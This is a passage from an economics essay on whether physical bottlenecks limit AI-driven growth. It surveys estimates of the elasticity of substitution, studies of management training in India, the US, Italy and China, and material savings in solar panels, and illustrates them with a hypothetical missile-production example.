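Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links slow growth, but doubt that people will be the weak link for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together. Real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. A would therefore use its AI to improve the guidance-unit line rather than the airframe line.

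Coey also objects that the model doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. AI may also change the model's parameters, which come from decades when computers couldn't do much of a scientist's work. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, and letting people and machines do a task jointly. Any of these changes might speed up growth, but Coey hasn't built the alternative model and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier.

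Peter McCluskey, of the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees more directly about dates. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including caring for a confused patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey expects that by about 2030, AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and robots will be able to do general physical work. On that assumption, McCluskey forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than double the rate in Jones's fast case.

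σ would still matter once the weak links were no longer human labour, because a low σ applies to any scarce input. McCluskey argues that it would stop mattering, but also expects energy to be one of the weak links that remain after 2030. The scarce input could grow faster, however, because an economy can build power stations faster than it can raise a new generation of workers.

Even slow automation of the last tasks might not prevent very fast growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns from data that production generates. If the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly, but growth still becomes explosive as long as the economy can keep adding capital.

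### One task in twenty

Binder answers the worry about the last tasks differently. If people must still do one task in twenty, workers replaced by machines in the other nineteen can move to it. Production could then grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and Binder expects that by then AI would probably have taken over the final tasks too.

Suppose A's missile industry employs 2,000 people, with 100 on each of twenty tasks. Machines take over nineteen tasks, and all 1,900 displaced workers move to the last one. That task now has twenty times as many people, so if output per worker stays the same, the industry can make twenty times as many missiles.

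The reply depends heavily on people moving to the tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which people always do 5 percent of tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the other 95 percent. At a σ of 0.3, their formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output if the number of people on the remaining tasks stays the same. If people started out spread evenly over all tasks and then all moved to the remaining 5 percent, output would rise a further twentyfold, to about 72 times its original level. With a σ close to zero, output would rise twentyfold if everyone moved and not at all if nobody did.

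In *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, the bottleneck is likewise weak if labour moves quickly into the remaining tasks and strong if it moves slowly. The model lets a central planner reassign all workers at every moment. Real workers need training, and some need to move house or get a security clearance. If only 300 of A's 1,900 displaced workers could learn the last task within a year, that task would have 400 workers instead of 100, enough for four times the output. It would be easy to staff the last task this way if it were packing crates, but much harder if it were casting explosives.

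Fully staffing the last task is not enough, because the machines that do the other nineteen tasks must also produce twenty times as much. In A's ten plants, those machines would reach capacity long before the last task ran out of people.

Moving people helps even less when the missing input is a machine or a material. If A lacks lithography machines, 1,900 extra workers can't print chips by hand. If A is short of an ingredient for its propellant, more people at the mixing station would only use up the stock sooner.

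Displaced workers could help build more lithography machines or open a plant that makes the ingredient. That might eventually remove the shortage, but A would first need tools and parts for the new plant, some of which may be scarce for the same reason. AI could instead look for a design that avoids the missing input. Jones and Tonetti allow new ways of performing a task but keep the list of tasks fixed, so we can't use their model to estimate how much A would gain from a missile that needs fewer steps. In Kremer's function, removing one step with a q of 0.9 yields 11 percent more good missiles from the same number of starts.

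## What measured elasticities show

No study has measured σ between advanced AI and factories. The nearest evidence covers loosely similar pairs of inputs, such as workers and machines, software and equipment, or researchers and computer chips. Most estimates are below 1, which favours the complements model, but they vary widely with the inputs, the method and how long firms had to adjust.

Most of the studies relate the mix of inputs that firms use to the prices they pay. For machinery K and labour L, the CES function implies:

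ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of a machine. Technology changes along with prices, so if machine tools get both cheaper and better over the same years, it is hard to know how much of the change in the mix of workers and machines came from the lower price. Economists therefore prefer to use price changes with an outside cause, such as a tariff cut, or differences in wages between places.

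### Workers and machines

*The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018) uses differences in local wages to estimate σ for US manufacturing plants. Plants used only slightly more machinery per worker where labour cost more. The estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

An industry can substitute machinery for labor more than its individual plants do. When wages rise, plants that rely less on labor gain a cost advantage and win orders from plants that rely on it more. The industry then uses more machinery per worker even if no plant has changed its methods. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) added this shift to the substitution inside plants and estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole, with a slight decline since 1970. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, the middle of this range.

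The size of the shift depends on how much plants differ in their use of machinery. A's ten missile plants are all the same kind, so moving orders between them would achieve little, and the lower range for single plants probably fits them better. If 70 percent of an industry's income goes to physical inputs, unlimited intelligence could raise its output by at most 17 percent if σ is 0.3, 43 percent if it is 0.5, and 130 percent if it is 0.7.

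Many published estimates are higher. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. It attributes the high average partly to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish some results more readily than others. It also attributes it to comparisons between whole countries and to methods that ignore how firms choose their amount of capital. Correcting for these problems reduces the average to 0.3. For the industry above, the correction lowers the ceiling from about 25 times today's output to 1.17 times.

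Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's elasticity estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which comes from a model that also includes goods bought from other firms. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, finds that the productivity of capital tends to fall when the productivity of labour rises, and suggests that tasks moving between workers and machines might explain this. Automation spreads the same machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. Over long periods, the production function therefore changes while economists are trying to measure it.

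### Software, computers and AI hardware

Software is a closer stand-in for AI cognition than labour is. Aum and Shin's *Is Software Eating the World?* divides the capital of Korean firms into equipment and software, and estimates a σ of 0.6 between equipment and labour but 1.6 between software and labour. Software therefore replaces workers fairly easily, as the substitution model predicts. But A is short of presses and furnaces, so the relevant σ is the one between software and equipment.

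Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, come closer by comparing information technology with firms' other inputs. Using a model of French firms, they find that σ is below 1 and that larger firms use more information technology relative to other inputs. Cheaper computers therefore help a firm grow, which further increases its demand for them. Ignoring firm size could make this extra demand look like substitution and lead to an overestimate of σ. If missile makers follow the same pattern, B's larger industry may also benefit more from cheap software than A's.

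Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, fit a production function for the US economy in which AI capital combines with a bundle of skilled workers and equipment. They estimate a σ of about 0.89 between AI and the bundle, and the estimate stays below 1 every time they repeat it on resampled data.

AI accounted for only about 2.4 percent of the combined income of AI, skilled workers and equipment. At that share, even with a σ as high as 0.89, a thousandfold increase in AI capital would raise the joint output of the three by about 12 percent if the number of skilled workers and the amount of equipment stayed the same. Unlimited AI capital would raise it by only about 23 percent.

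These figures are for hardware, however, and leave out better algorithms. Luduvice and Pinheiro calculate that the quality-adjusted price of AI chips fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. But this series is too short for their main estimate, so they use official figures on computers and related equipment instead. The 0.89 also describes skilled workers and equipment together, so σ between AI and machine tools alone could be quite different. The model assumes a σ of 1 for buildings.

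*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, also assumes the value of σ that matters most for A. It sets σ between physical capital and a bundle of AI and labour at exactly 1, because capital's share of income has been stable in most countries. It adds that existing estimates of σ between capital and labour cover traditional capital, not AI.

### Researchers and computing power in AI laboratories

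AI laboratories combine thinking with physical capital, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI that does research could keep speeding up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. If the two inputs are complements, progress could accelerate without limit only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone could also set off an intelligence explosion, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

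The data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. The equation above gives a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. A second version of the model gives −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace computing power at all.

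The results differ because one version measures the physical input as raw computation, while the other measures it as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest model. The second version uses experiments of that size because ideas that work on a small model may fail on a large one.

Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while researchers' wages stay the same. A laboratory responds by using 100 times as much research computation per researcher, but its largest training run also becomes 100 times bigger. If the input is measured as raw computation, σ is 2, because a tenfold fall in price led to a 100-fold rise in use per researcher. But each full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and the laboratory runs as many per researcher as before, so σ is zero if the input is measured in full-size experiments.

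The same choice arises in a factory. If each new generation of missile needs twice as much machining as the last, a country that doubles its machine tools has more physical capital measured by the number of tools, but no more measured by how many of the new missiles those tools can machine.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a laboratory could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research and development computation going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.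 An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 if Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of computation differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but an elasticity below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

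Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, with seven others, and it calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest measuring directly how much better AI raises research productivity, which doesn't require knowing σ. By their rough calculation, a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

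### Energy after the oil shocks

Oil prices jumped in the 1970s and stayed high for years, so economists can compare the immediate response with the later one. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) find that US data fit only a very low short-run σ between energy and the combination of capital and labour. They called it "near Leontief" in an earlier version, meaning that the economy uses the inputs in almost fixed proportions, so more workers or machines could hardly make up for missing fuel in the short run.

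But the high prices also made it profitable to find ways to save energy. Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy-saving innovation increased sharply when the oil shocks hit, which implies considerable substitution in the long run.

Casey (2017) models both responses with a "putty-clay" economy, in which a firm can choose how much energy a new machine will need but can't change that once the machine is in place. A steelmaker might buy a more efficient furnace when fuel becomes expensive, but it can't make its old furnace burn much less. Energy use then falls only as fast as firms replace their equipment.

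This history gives some support to both models of AI. Inventing the energy-saving methods took research, and AI could do such research much faster. But in a putty-clay economy the savings arrive with new machines, and A lacks machines. AI could help A save fuel or substitute one kind of machine for another, but that would not show that A can do without machines in general.

### Parts after an earthquake, materials after a tariff cut

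The March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan cut off parts that US factories depended on. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month and did not return to its trend until July. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar used US census and customs records to follow the firms that imported from Japan (*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, 2015).

The US subsidiaries of Japanese companies suffered most. Their output fell immediately, by roughly the same proportion as their imports. Boehm and colleagues inferred each firm's normal input mix from the months before the earthquake, then estimated σ from how its output changed as parts ran short. This avoids assuming that firms were choosing their inputs freely during the disaster.

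For the subsidiaries, the estimated σ is 0.2 between different materials, and only 0.03 between materials and the combination of capital and labour. The subsidiaries still had their machines and workers, but could do almost nothing with them to replace the missing parts. Other firms that used Japanese inputs could substitute between materials somewhat more easily, with a σ of 0.42 to 0.62. The subsidiaries bought mostly from their own corporate groups, and such parts may be especially hard to find elsewhere.

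This is strong evidence that if an enemy cut off A's supply of guidance units, A's other factories could not make up the loss in the first few months. It is harder to say whether far better planners would have found more substitutes in 2011, because the study measures what the firms' existing staff achieved.

*The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2022) studies a slower and more lasting change. India opened to trade in 1991 and cut its import tariffs, which had varied widely between goods, to around 30 percent. The cuts changed the relative prices of materials for reasons unrelated to any individual plant's actions. The paper compares surveys of manufacturing plants from 1989 and 1996, so the plants had up to seven years to adapt.

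They estimate a σ of 3.1 (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.4) between eight broad types of material, such as metals, plastics and wood. Plants shifted readily toward whichever materials had become cheaper. But σ was only 0.4 between energy, materials and services. It was 0.6 between these purchased inputs and the combination of capital and labour, so machines and workers were poor substitutes for purchased inputs even after seven years.

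The Indian and Japanese studies cover different time spans, plants in different countries, and different inputs. One looks at substitution between metal and plastic, the other between Japanese parts and parts from elsewhere. But *Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2026) also reports much lower elasticities over shorter periods and for more temporary price changes, so time probably accounts for a good part of the difference between the two studies' elasticities.

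### Why substitution gets easier with time

In the first weeks of a shortage, a plant can run down its stocks and call other suppliers. Within a year or so, it may be able to approve a different part, retrain its workers and change the layout of its lines. Replacing the machines or inventing a process that needs fewer of them takes longer. Each adjustment adds a way to use less of the scarce input, so σ tends to rise over time.

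Firms also have to believe the change will last. In 2011, a car plant would have gained little by redesigning a part it expected to receive again by summer. An Indian plant had much more reason to adapt to a permanent tariff cut. Peter and Ruane cite trade research in which the full response to a price change takes seven to ten years.

AI could speed up the thinking involved in this process. It could search for suppliers, check whether a new part fits, or design a new production method in days instead of months. It would do less to speed up pouring foundations and delivering machine tools. The σ that economists measured over seven years might therefore apply sooner in a country with excellent AI, though nobody has tested how much sooner.

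For a war that lasts a year or two, the estimates support a σ well below 1 in A's existing plants. The case for a low σ is weaker over a decade, but the Indian results are a reason not to assume that complements always become substitutes with time. Over seven years, individual materials became easy to substitute for one another, but the broader groups of inputs remained complements.

### From small price changes to a thousandfold fall

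If the price of a given AI task keeps falling at its recent pace, it will drop about a thousandfold in five years. AI chips became only about thirty times cheaper over the eleven years that Luduvice and Pinheiro cover, and the wage differences and tariff cuts in the other studies were far smaller. Peter and Ruane say their method measures a local elasticity, which holds for changes like those they observed. It holds for much larger changes only if σ stays constant, as the CES function assumes.

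Replacing test firings with simulations shows how wrong this assumption can be. Suppose half the machine work in A's plants is casting, which only machines can do. The other half is testing, where thinking and machines substitute for each other with a σ of 3, and A spends as much on thinking as on machines for testing. Each missile needs fixed amounts of casting and testing.

When thinking becomes 10 percent cheaper, A uses more of it and fewer machines in testing. An economist who looked at the plants as a whole would measure a σ of about 2.2. If the price of thinking fell a thousandfold, A could at most double its missile output per machine, because each missile would still need the same amount of casting even if AI did all the testing and A converted every testing machine to casting. A CES function with a σ of 2.2 would instead predict that A could make several hundred thousand times as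 many missiles per machine.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a forum post, makes the same objection to a forecast that AI could raise output enormously by automating remote work. The forecast assumes a σ far above 1. The post argues that we can't tell from today's overall σ whether a bottleneck lies further ahead, and that the likely gains are far smaller than forecast.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI research. AI may be especially good at improving parts of the work that are easy to check, such as the code that makes chips run efficiently. But if that code already reaches half of the highest possible efficiency, its efficiency can only double. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI could improve the remaining parts. Forecasts that extrapolate AI's contribution from the fast phase would therefore be far too high.

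Extrapolation can also make the forecast too low. An economist who measured a σ near zero for energy at the start of the 1970s would have missed the energy-saving inventions that followed. Similarly, an estimate from today's missile plants would leave out processes that AI has yet to invent.

One safer approach is to measure the effect of AI repeatedly as it improves. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this for AI research, to find out whether the contribution of better AI is growing or shrinking. A could record how many more missiles each improvement in AI yields while the machinery stays the same. Shrinking gains would be a sign of a nearby ceiling, and A could detect this without knowing σ exactly.

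The table lists the main estimates by pair of inputs.

| Inputs | Setting | σ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | Single US manufacturing plants | 0.3–0.5 | Raval |
| Capital and labour | US manufacturing as a whole | 0.5–0.7 | Oberfield and Raval |
| Capital and labour | Model that includes purchased goods | 0.4–0.5 | Young, cited by Jones and Tonetti |
| Capital and labour | 121 studies | 0.9 on average, 0.3 after correction | Havranek and colleagues |
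| Software and labour | Korean firms | 1.6 | Aum and Shin |
| Information technology and other inputs | French firms | Below 1 | Lashkari and colleagues |
| AI hardware and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment | US economy | 0.89 | Luduvice and Pinheiro |
| Raw computation and researchers | Four AI laboratories | 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu |
| Full-size experiments and researchers | Four AI laboratories | −0.10, in effect zero | Whitfill and Wu |
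| Energy and capital with labour | US economy | Near zero at first, higher in the long run | Hassler and colleagues |
| Materials and capital with labour | US subsidiaries of Japanese firms, months after the earthquake | 0.03 | Boehm and colleagues |
| Different materials | US subsidiaries of Japanese firms, months after the earthquake | 0.2 | Boehm and colleagues |
| Different materials | Indian plants, up to seven years | 3.1 | Peter and Ruane |
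| Purchased inputs and capital with labour | Indian plants, up to seven years | 0.6 | Peter and Ruane |

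## Studies that changed know-how and machines separately

Economists infer elasticities mostly from prices and shortages, which don't show directly what happens when a factory gains know-how but keeps the same machines. Four programs provide more direct evidence. In each, outside experts taught managers and engineers to plan production, catch defects early and maintain machines, which is much of what country A would want AI to do in its missile plants. In two of the programs, some plants received modern machines, with or without the training.

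### Know-how without new machines

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports the only randomized trial of the four, which ran from 2008 to 2010 in 28 Indian plants belonging to 17 makers of woven cotton fabric. The researchers arranged free consulting for plants picked at random. The control plants received only a diagnosis of their problems and typically didn't adopt the harder practices, such as daily quality meetings. In the first year, the full consulting raised productivity by 17 percent relative to the control plants.

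Output rose less than productivity, which also counts savings on inputs. A smaller stock of yarn, for example, raises productivity without producing more cloth. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that output rose 9.4 percent, while quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. For A, which is short of missiles, the output figure is the better guide. A 9.4 percent increase would mean 1,094 missiles a year instead of 1,000.

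Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that, nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices but were still clearly ahead of the control plants. Two of the most common reasons were that managers had left and that the director had no time. AI might avoid both problems. The 2018 working paper by Bloom and colleagues also found a lasting gap in performance, though its size is uncertain. The Innovation Growth Lab reports a 26.7 percent rise in looms per employee. A World Bank brief by Bloom and colleagues reports more looms and fewer workers, but neither change was statistically significant, and seventeen firms are too few to measure such changes precisely.

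The US government had tried management training on a much larger scale between 1940 and 1945, when its Training Within Industry program taught firms involved in war production. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) follows all 11,575 firms that applied to the program. Chance played a large part in which firms got instructors. An earlier draft, *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2019), uses this to separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between firms.

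Sales of trained firms rose by 5.3 percent in the first year and were 21.7 percent higher after eight years and 16 percent after ten. Other economists reproduced these main findings in a comment on *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*. But a firm can also increase its sales by hiring workers, buying machines or raising prices, so the first-year figure is the best guide, though only an approximate one, to what better methods added to the output of existing machines.

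In Italy, the United States offered training and machines separately. Under the Marshall Plan, its aid program for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War, manufacturers with 10 to 250 employees in five regions could apply for study trips to American factories, subsidized loans to buy American machines, or both. In 1952, after the firms had applied, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget, and only firms in five provinces took part. In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Giorcelli (2019) compared these firms with others that had applied for the same help but lost it to the cut. The two groups had been growing at similar rates beforehand.

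Giorcelli reports that training alone raised productivity by 15 percent within a year and by 49.3 percent after 15 years. These firms had a lot of room to improve. A 2016 draft by Giorcelli quotes an American report from 1949 that described Italian plants as badly organized, with so little maintenance that machines often broke down. According to Gridium's *Training from the 1950s worth 3.3% a year*, a company blog post about the study, 65 percent of the trained firms began routine maintenance, and time lost to repairs fell by 22.3 percent. AI that schedules repairs could bring A the same kind of gain, unless A's plants already schedule them well.

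The 15-year gain is harder to apply to A because the machines changed too. Trained firms found it easier to borrow and spent some of the money on new plants and equipment. In the draft, their investment rates rose by 43.5 percent. Giorcelli also measured productivity by revenue, so a firm that learned to advertise and raise its prices would look more productive even if it made no more goods. Adjusting for this lowered the estimates in the draft, but they followed the same pattern over time.

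### Machines without know-how

The American machines could do the same work as European ones in less than half the time. Yet according to Gridium, Italian firms that bought them and sent nobody for training became only about 11.5 percent more productive over ten years and then stopped improving. UCLA Economics, Giorcelli's department, suggests in a summary of the study that the firms didn't know how to repair foreign machines, so breakdowns eventually ended the benefit.

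Giorcelli explains in *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run* (Microeconomic Insights) that the machines mostly helped firms that were already more productive, while training most helped larger firms that had been less productive. Less productive firms may have been unable to make full use of advanced equipment.

A larger test of machines without training took place in China. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to equip 304 Chinese steel plants with its best machinery and to send experts to train each plant's engineers, supervisors and technicians for about three years. The plants started up with old Chinese equipment while they waited. Fires and railway accidents destroyed some of the machinery, and the experts' translators took longer than planned to learn Chinese. In July 1960, after the two governments had fallen out, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts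 and stopped all deliveries.

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) compares three groups of plants over 40 years: 98 that received both machines and training, 91 that received only machines, and 115 that received neither. Before the transfers, the groups had similar output, productivity and staff. According to the historical records, what each plant received differed because of delays, not because the most promising plants were chosen.

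Three of the plants were meant to copy the same Soviet blast-furnace works. Bautou received both the furnace and the Soviet experts, while Tangshan received the furnace but the experts had to go home before they reached it. Taiyuan received neither, because a fire destroyed its furnace before delivery. Gardner Clark, who studied both countries' steel industries, visited in the early 1960s. He found systematic quality control at Bautou, but at Tangshan he found workers copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping an enormous amount of steel.

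In the full sample, plants that got only machines did not make significantly more steel in the first two years than plants that got neither. After seven years they were making 12 percent more, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer significant after 20 years. This was a small gain from some of the best steel equipment in the world. A lack of know-how limited what these plants could make, whereas A has excellent AI and too few machines.

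### Machines and know-how together

Chinese plants that got the training as well as machines made 7.9 percent more steel after two years than plants that got only machines, and 19.1 percent more within 20 years. The two groups employed about as many workers and used similar amounts of coke and iron, and their capital stock was comparable for the first ten years. The gain in those ten years is therefore the best evidence in the four studies of how much know-how adds when the machines stay the same.

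Soviet experts showed the trained plants how to determine the chemical composition of molten iron in two minutes instead of 50, so workers could check quality during production rather than at the end. Scrap fell by 7 to 16 percent relative to the plants without training. Trained plants also did more preventive maintenance, and unexpected breakdowns stopped their machines less often.

After 40 years the gap in output had grown to 48.7 percent, but by then the plants' machines had changed too. Soviet equipment was becoming obsolete by the late 1960s. China had little contact with foreign suppliers, and the trained plants were much more likely to develop and adopt newer methods, including furnaces that cast steel continuously instead of pouring it into separate molds. A continuous-casting furnace cost about 44 million yuan, and an average plant retained only about 8 to 18 million yuan in profit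 a year. Giorcelli and Li calculate that a plant could pay for such an upgrade in about six years, so know-how also added to physical capital, but slowly.

The Italian firms that received both training and machines gained 12.1 percent more over 15 years than the sum of the two separate gains.

| Program | Know-how alone | Machines alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2008–2010 | Productivity up 17% and output up 9.4% in the first year | Not tested | Not tested |
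| US war production, 1940–1945 | Sales up 5.3% in the first year, 21.7% after eight years, 16% after ten | Not tested | Not tested |
| Italy, 1952–1958 | Productivity up 15% in the first year, 49.3% after 15 years | Productivity up about 11.5% after ten years, then flat | 12.1% more than the sum of the separate gains after 15 years |
| China, 1950s | Not tested | Output up 12% after seven years, no significant gain after 20 | Output up a further 7.9% after two years, 19.1% after 20 and 48.7% after 40, relative to machines alone |

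The Chinese study included no plants that received only training, so it can't show whether Soviet experts would have achieved as much with the old Chinese equipment. Only the Italian study tested training alone, machines alone, and both together.

### What the gains imply for σ

The Italian results allow a rough test of whether σ between know-how and machines is below 1. A combined gain larger than the two separate gains compounded points to a σ below 1. In the CES function with equal weights, doubling both P and I always doubles output. At a σ of 0.5, doubling either input alone raises output by 33 percent, and two such gains compound to 78 percent, less than the 100 percent from doubling both. At a σ of 2, each separate gain is 46 percent, and the two compound to 112 percent. At a σ of exactly 1, the separate gains compound to 100 percent, the same as the combined gain.

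In Italy, gains of 49.3 percent from know-how and 11.5 percent from machines would multiply to a combined gain of about 66 percent. The actual combined gain was about 73 percent, which suggests that know-how and machines are complements. This conclusion would hold for any gain from machines below about 25 percent.

But the margin is small, and firms chose which help to apply for. Those that wanted both may have been better able to benefit from either. Strictly speaking, the test also applies to output, while Giorcelli measured productivity. The Italian evidence therefore supports a σ below 1 but doesn't show how far below.

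The gains from know-how alone are weak evidence about σ. In the same CES function, intelligence must rise by 41 percent to raise output by 17 percent if σ is 0.5, and by 35 percent if σ is 2. Nobody measured how much the consultants raised useful intelligence in the Indian weaving plants, so the result fits both values.

The difference would appear if the plants kept improving. If intelligence rose by the same percentage ten times in a row, the tenth rise would add only about 1 percent to output at a σ of 0.5, but about 28 percent at a σ of 2. None of the studies followed plants through close to ten rounds of improvement.

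Firms in the wartime program could receive training in several fields, which gives a small hint about later rounds. In a 2020 draft, Bianchi and Giorcelli list complementarities among these fields as one reason the gains lasted. Training in one field made training in another more valuable, which is the opposite of saturation. O-ring production predicts this for plants that do several steps badly, so the pattern may only mean that the firms were still far from their ceiling.

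### How much slack an average plant has

All four programs brought ordinary plants closer to what the best American or Soviet plants, or leading consultants, already knew how to do. A plant's remaining gap with the best plants therefore roughly measures its remaining slack, the extra output it could get from its existing inputs if people ran it better.

Binder estimates that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder expects AI to close only about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects pricing, location and errors in the data. The estimate of a third comes from *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019), which used surveys of 35,000 US plants in 2010 and again in 2015. Management accounted for more than 20 percent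 of the variation in productivity, about as much as, or more than, research spending, information technology or workers' skills.

A third of 50 percent is about 17 percent, which happens to match the gain in India. Binder's central case assumes that half of such a gain makes all inputs more productive and the other half only saves labour, so plants short of machines would gain about 8 percent. If A's plants are average, AI that ran them as well as the best plants are run would raise output from 1,000 missiles to about 1,080, or to 1,170 if the whole gain applied to machines. Both figures are far below the 1,430 missiles in the opening example, which assumed much more slack than Binder finds in the average US plant.

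AI might produce this gain quickly. About 40 percent of the variation in management practices across US plants is between plants of the same firm, so many companies already use better methods at one of their own plants. In India, the new practices spread to other plants of the same firms but hardly at all to other firms. An AI system that learned the methods of A's best plant could apply them in the other nine without waiting for managers to retrain or change jobs.

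Plants in poorer countries have more room to improve. In India and China, plants at the 90th percentile are more than four times as productive as those at the 10th, compared with about twice in the United States. Training in the Italian program also helped the weaker firms most. So if B is the less advanced country, ordinary AI could add more to its forty plants than excellent AI adds to A's ten.

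But the 90th percentile is not a physical limit. An AI that understood propellant chemistry better than any engineer might get much more out of A's mixers than the best plant does today. The four programs can't confirm or rule this out, because their experts taught methods that already worked elsewhere, and none of the programs tested intelligence far beyond that of the people who normally run factories.

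The results for machines without training are more encouraging for A when it opens new plants. If A converts a car-parts factory to make rocket motors, its workers may at first resemble those at Tangshan, who had good equipment but little idea how to use it. Binder's 17 percent covers established industries, so it probably understates the slack in such a plant. AI that supplied the missing know-how could save A years of scrapped motors, though A would still need the factory and the machines.

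## Designs that needed less material and fewer factories

The experts in those four programs mostly taught plants to make the same products with fewer mistakes. Engineers can also change the product, or how it is made, so that each unit takes less metal or less machine time. If A halved everything physical that a missile needs, its ten plants would be equivalent to twenty. In the earlier example with a σ of 0.5, A would then overtake B, with an output of 3.33 against 2.67. How much AI could help A therefore depends on how large such savings can be and how long they take to achieve.

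### How a design replaces physical inputs

The simplest design change is to put less material into each unit, for example by making a casing thinner. Engineers can also merge several parts into one, which removes machining and assembly steps and the errors workers make in them. They can change a process so that a machine finishes more units an hour, or switch from a scarce material to a common one. They can also make each unit more effective so that the country needs fewer, as when one precise weapon replaces several imprecise ones.

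Using less of an input raises output only if that input limits production. When a design needs its inputs in fixed proportions, output is the smallest of the ratios S/a, where S is the available amount of an input and a is the amount needed per unit. Suppose each missile takes 100 kilograms of a special steel and 20 hours on a machine tool, and A has 100 tonnes of the steel and 20,000 machine hours a year. Each input allows 1,000 missiles. If a lighter casing cut the steel needed per missile to 80 kilograms, A would have enough steel for 1,250 missiles but enough machine hours for only 1,000. If the lighter casing also cut machine time to 16 hours per missile, A could make 1,250.

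### Solar panels

Most solar panels contain thin slices of purified silicon, called wafers. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, collected figures for typical panels and plants in 1980, 2001 and 2012. The table gives the weight of silicon per watt, calculated by dividing the cost of silicon per watt by the price of silicon.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
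|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer thickness (thousandths of a millimetre) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Share of the silicon that ends up in wafers | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Share of production that passes inspection | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Silicon per watt (grams) | 86 | 16 | 5–6 |
| Power per panel (watts) | 58 | 164 | 299 |
| Panels per plant per year | 17,200 | 80,900 | 3,350,000 |

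The silicon needed per watt of solar panel capacity fell about fifteenfold between 1980 and 2012. Thinner wafers reduced it by a factor of 2.8, less waste by 2.25, more efficient panels by 1.9, and fewer rejects by about 1.3. With 1,000 tonnes of purified silicon, the industry could make about 12 megawatts of panels in 1980 and about 180 megawatts in 2012.

Using less silicon per watt also meant fewer factories. *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics* (2019) explains that the investment needed for every step before the wafers are sawn falls in proportion to the silicon used per watt. A plant purifying the same amount of silicon could therefore supply about fifteen times as much solar power in 2012 as in 1980. Later steps gained less. The investment an assembly line needs depends more on the number of panels than on their weight, and each panel delivered about five times as much power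 in 2012 as in 1980 because the wafers were larger and more efficient.

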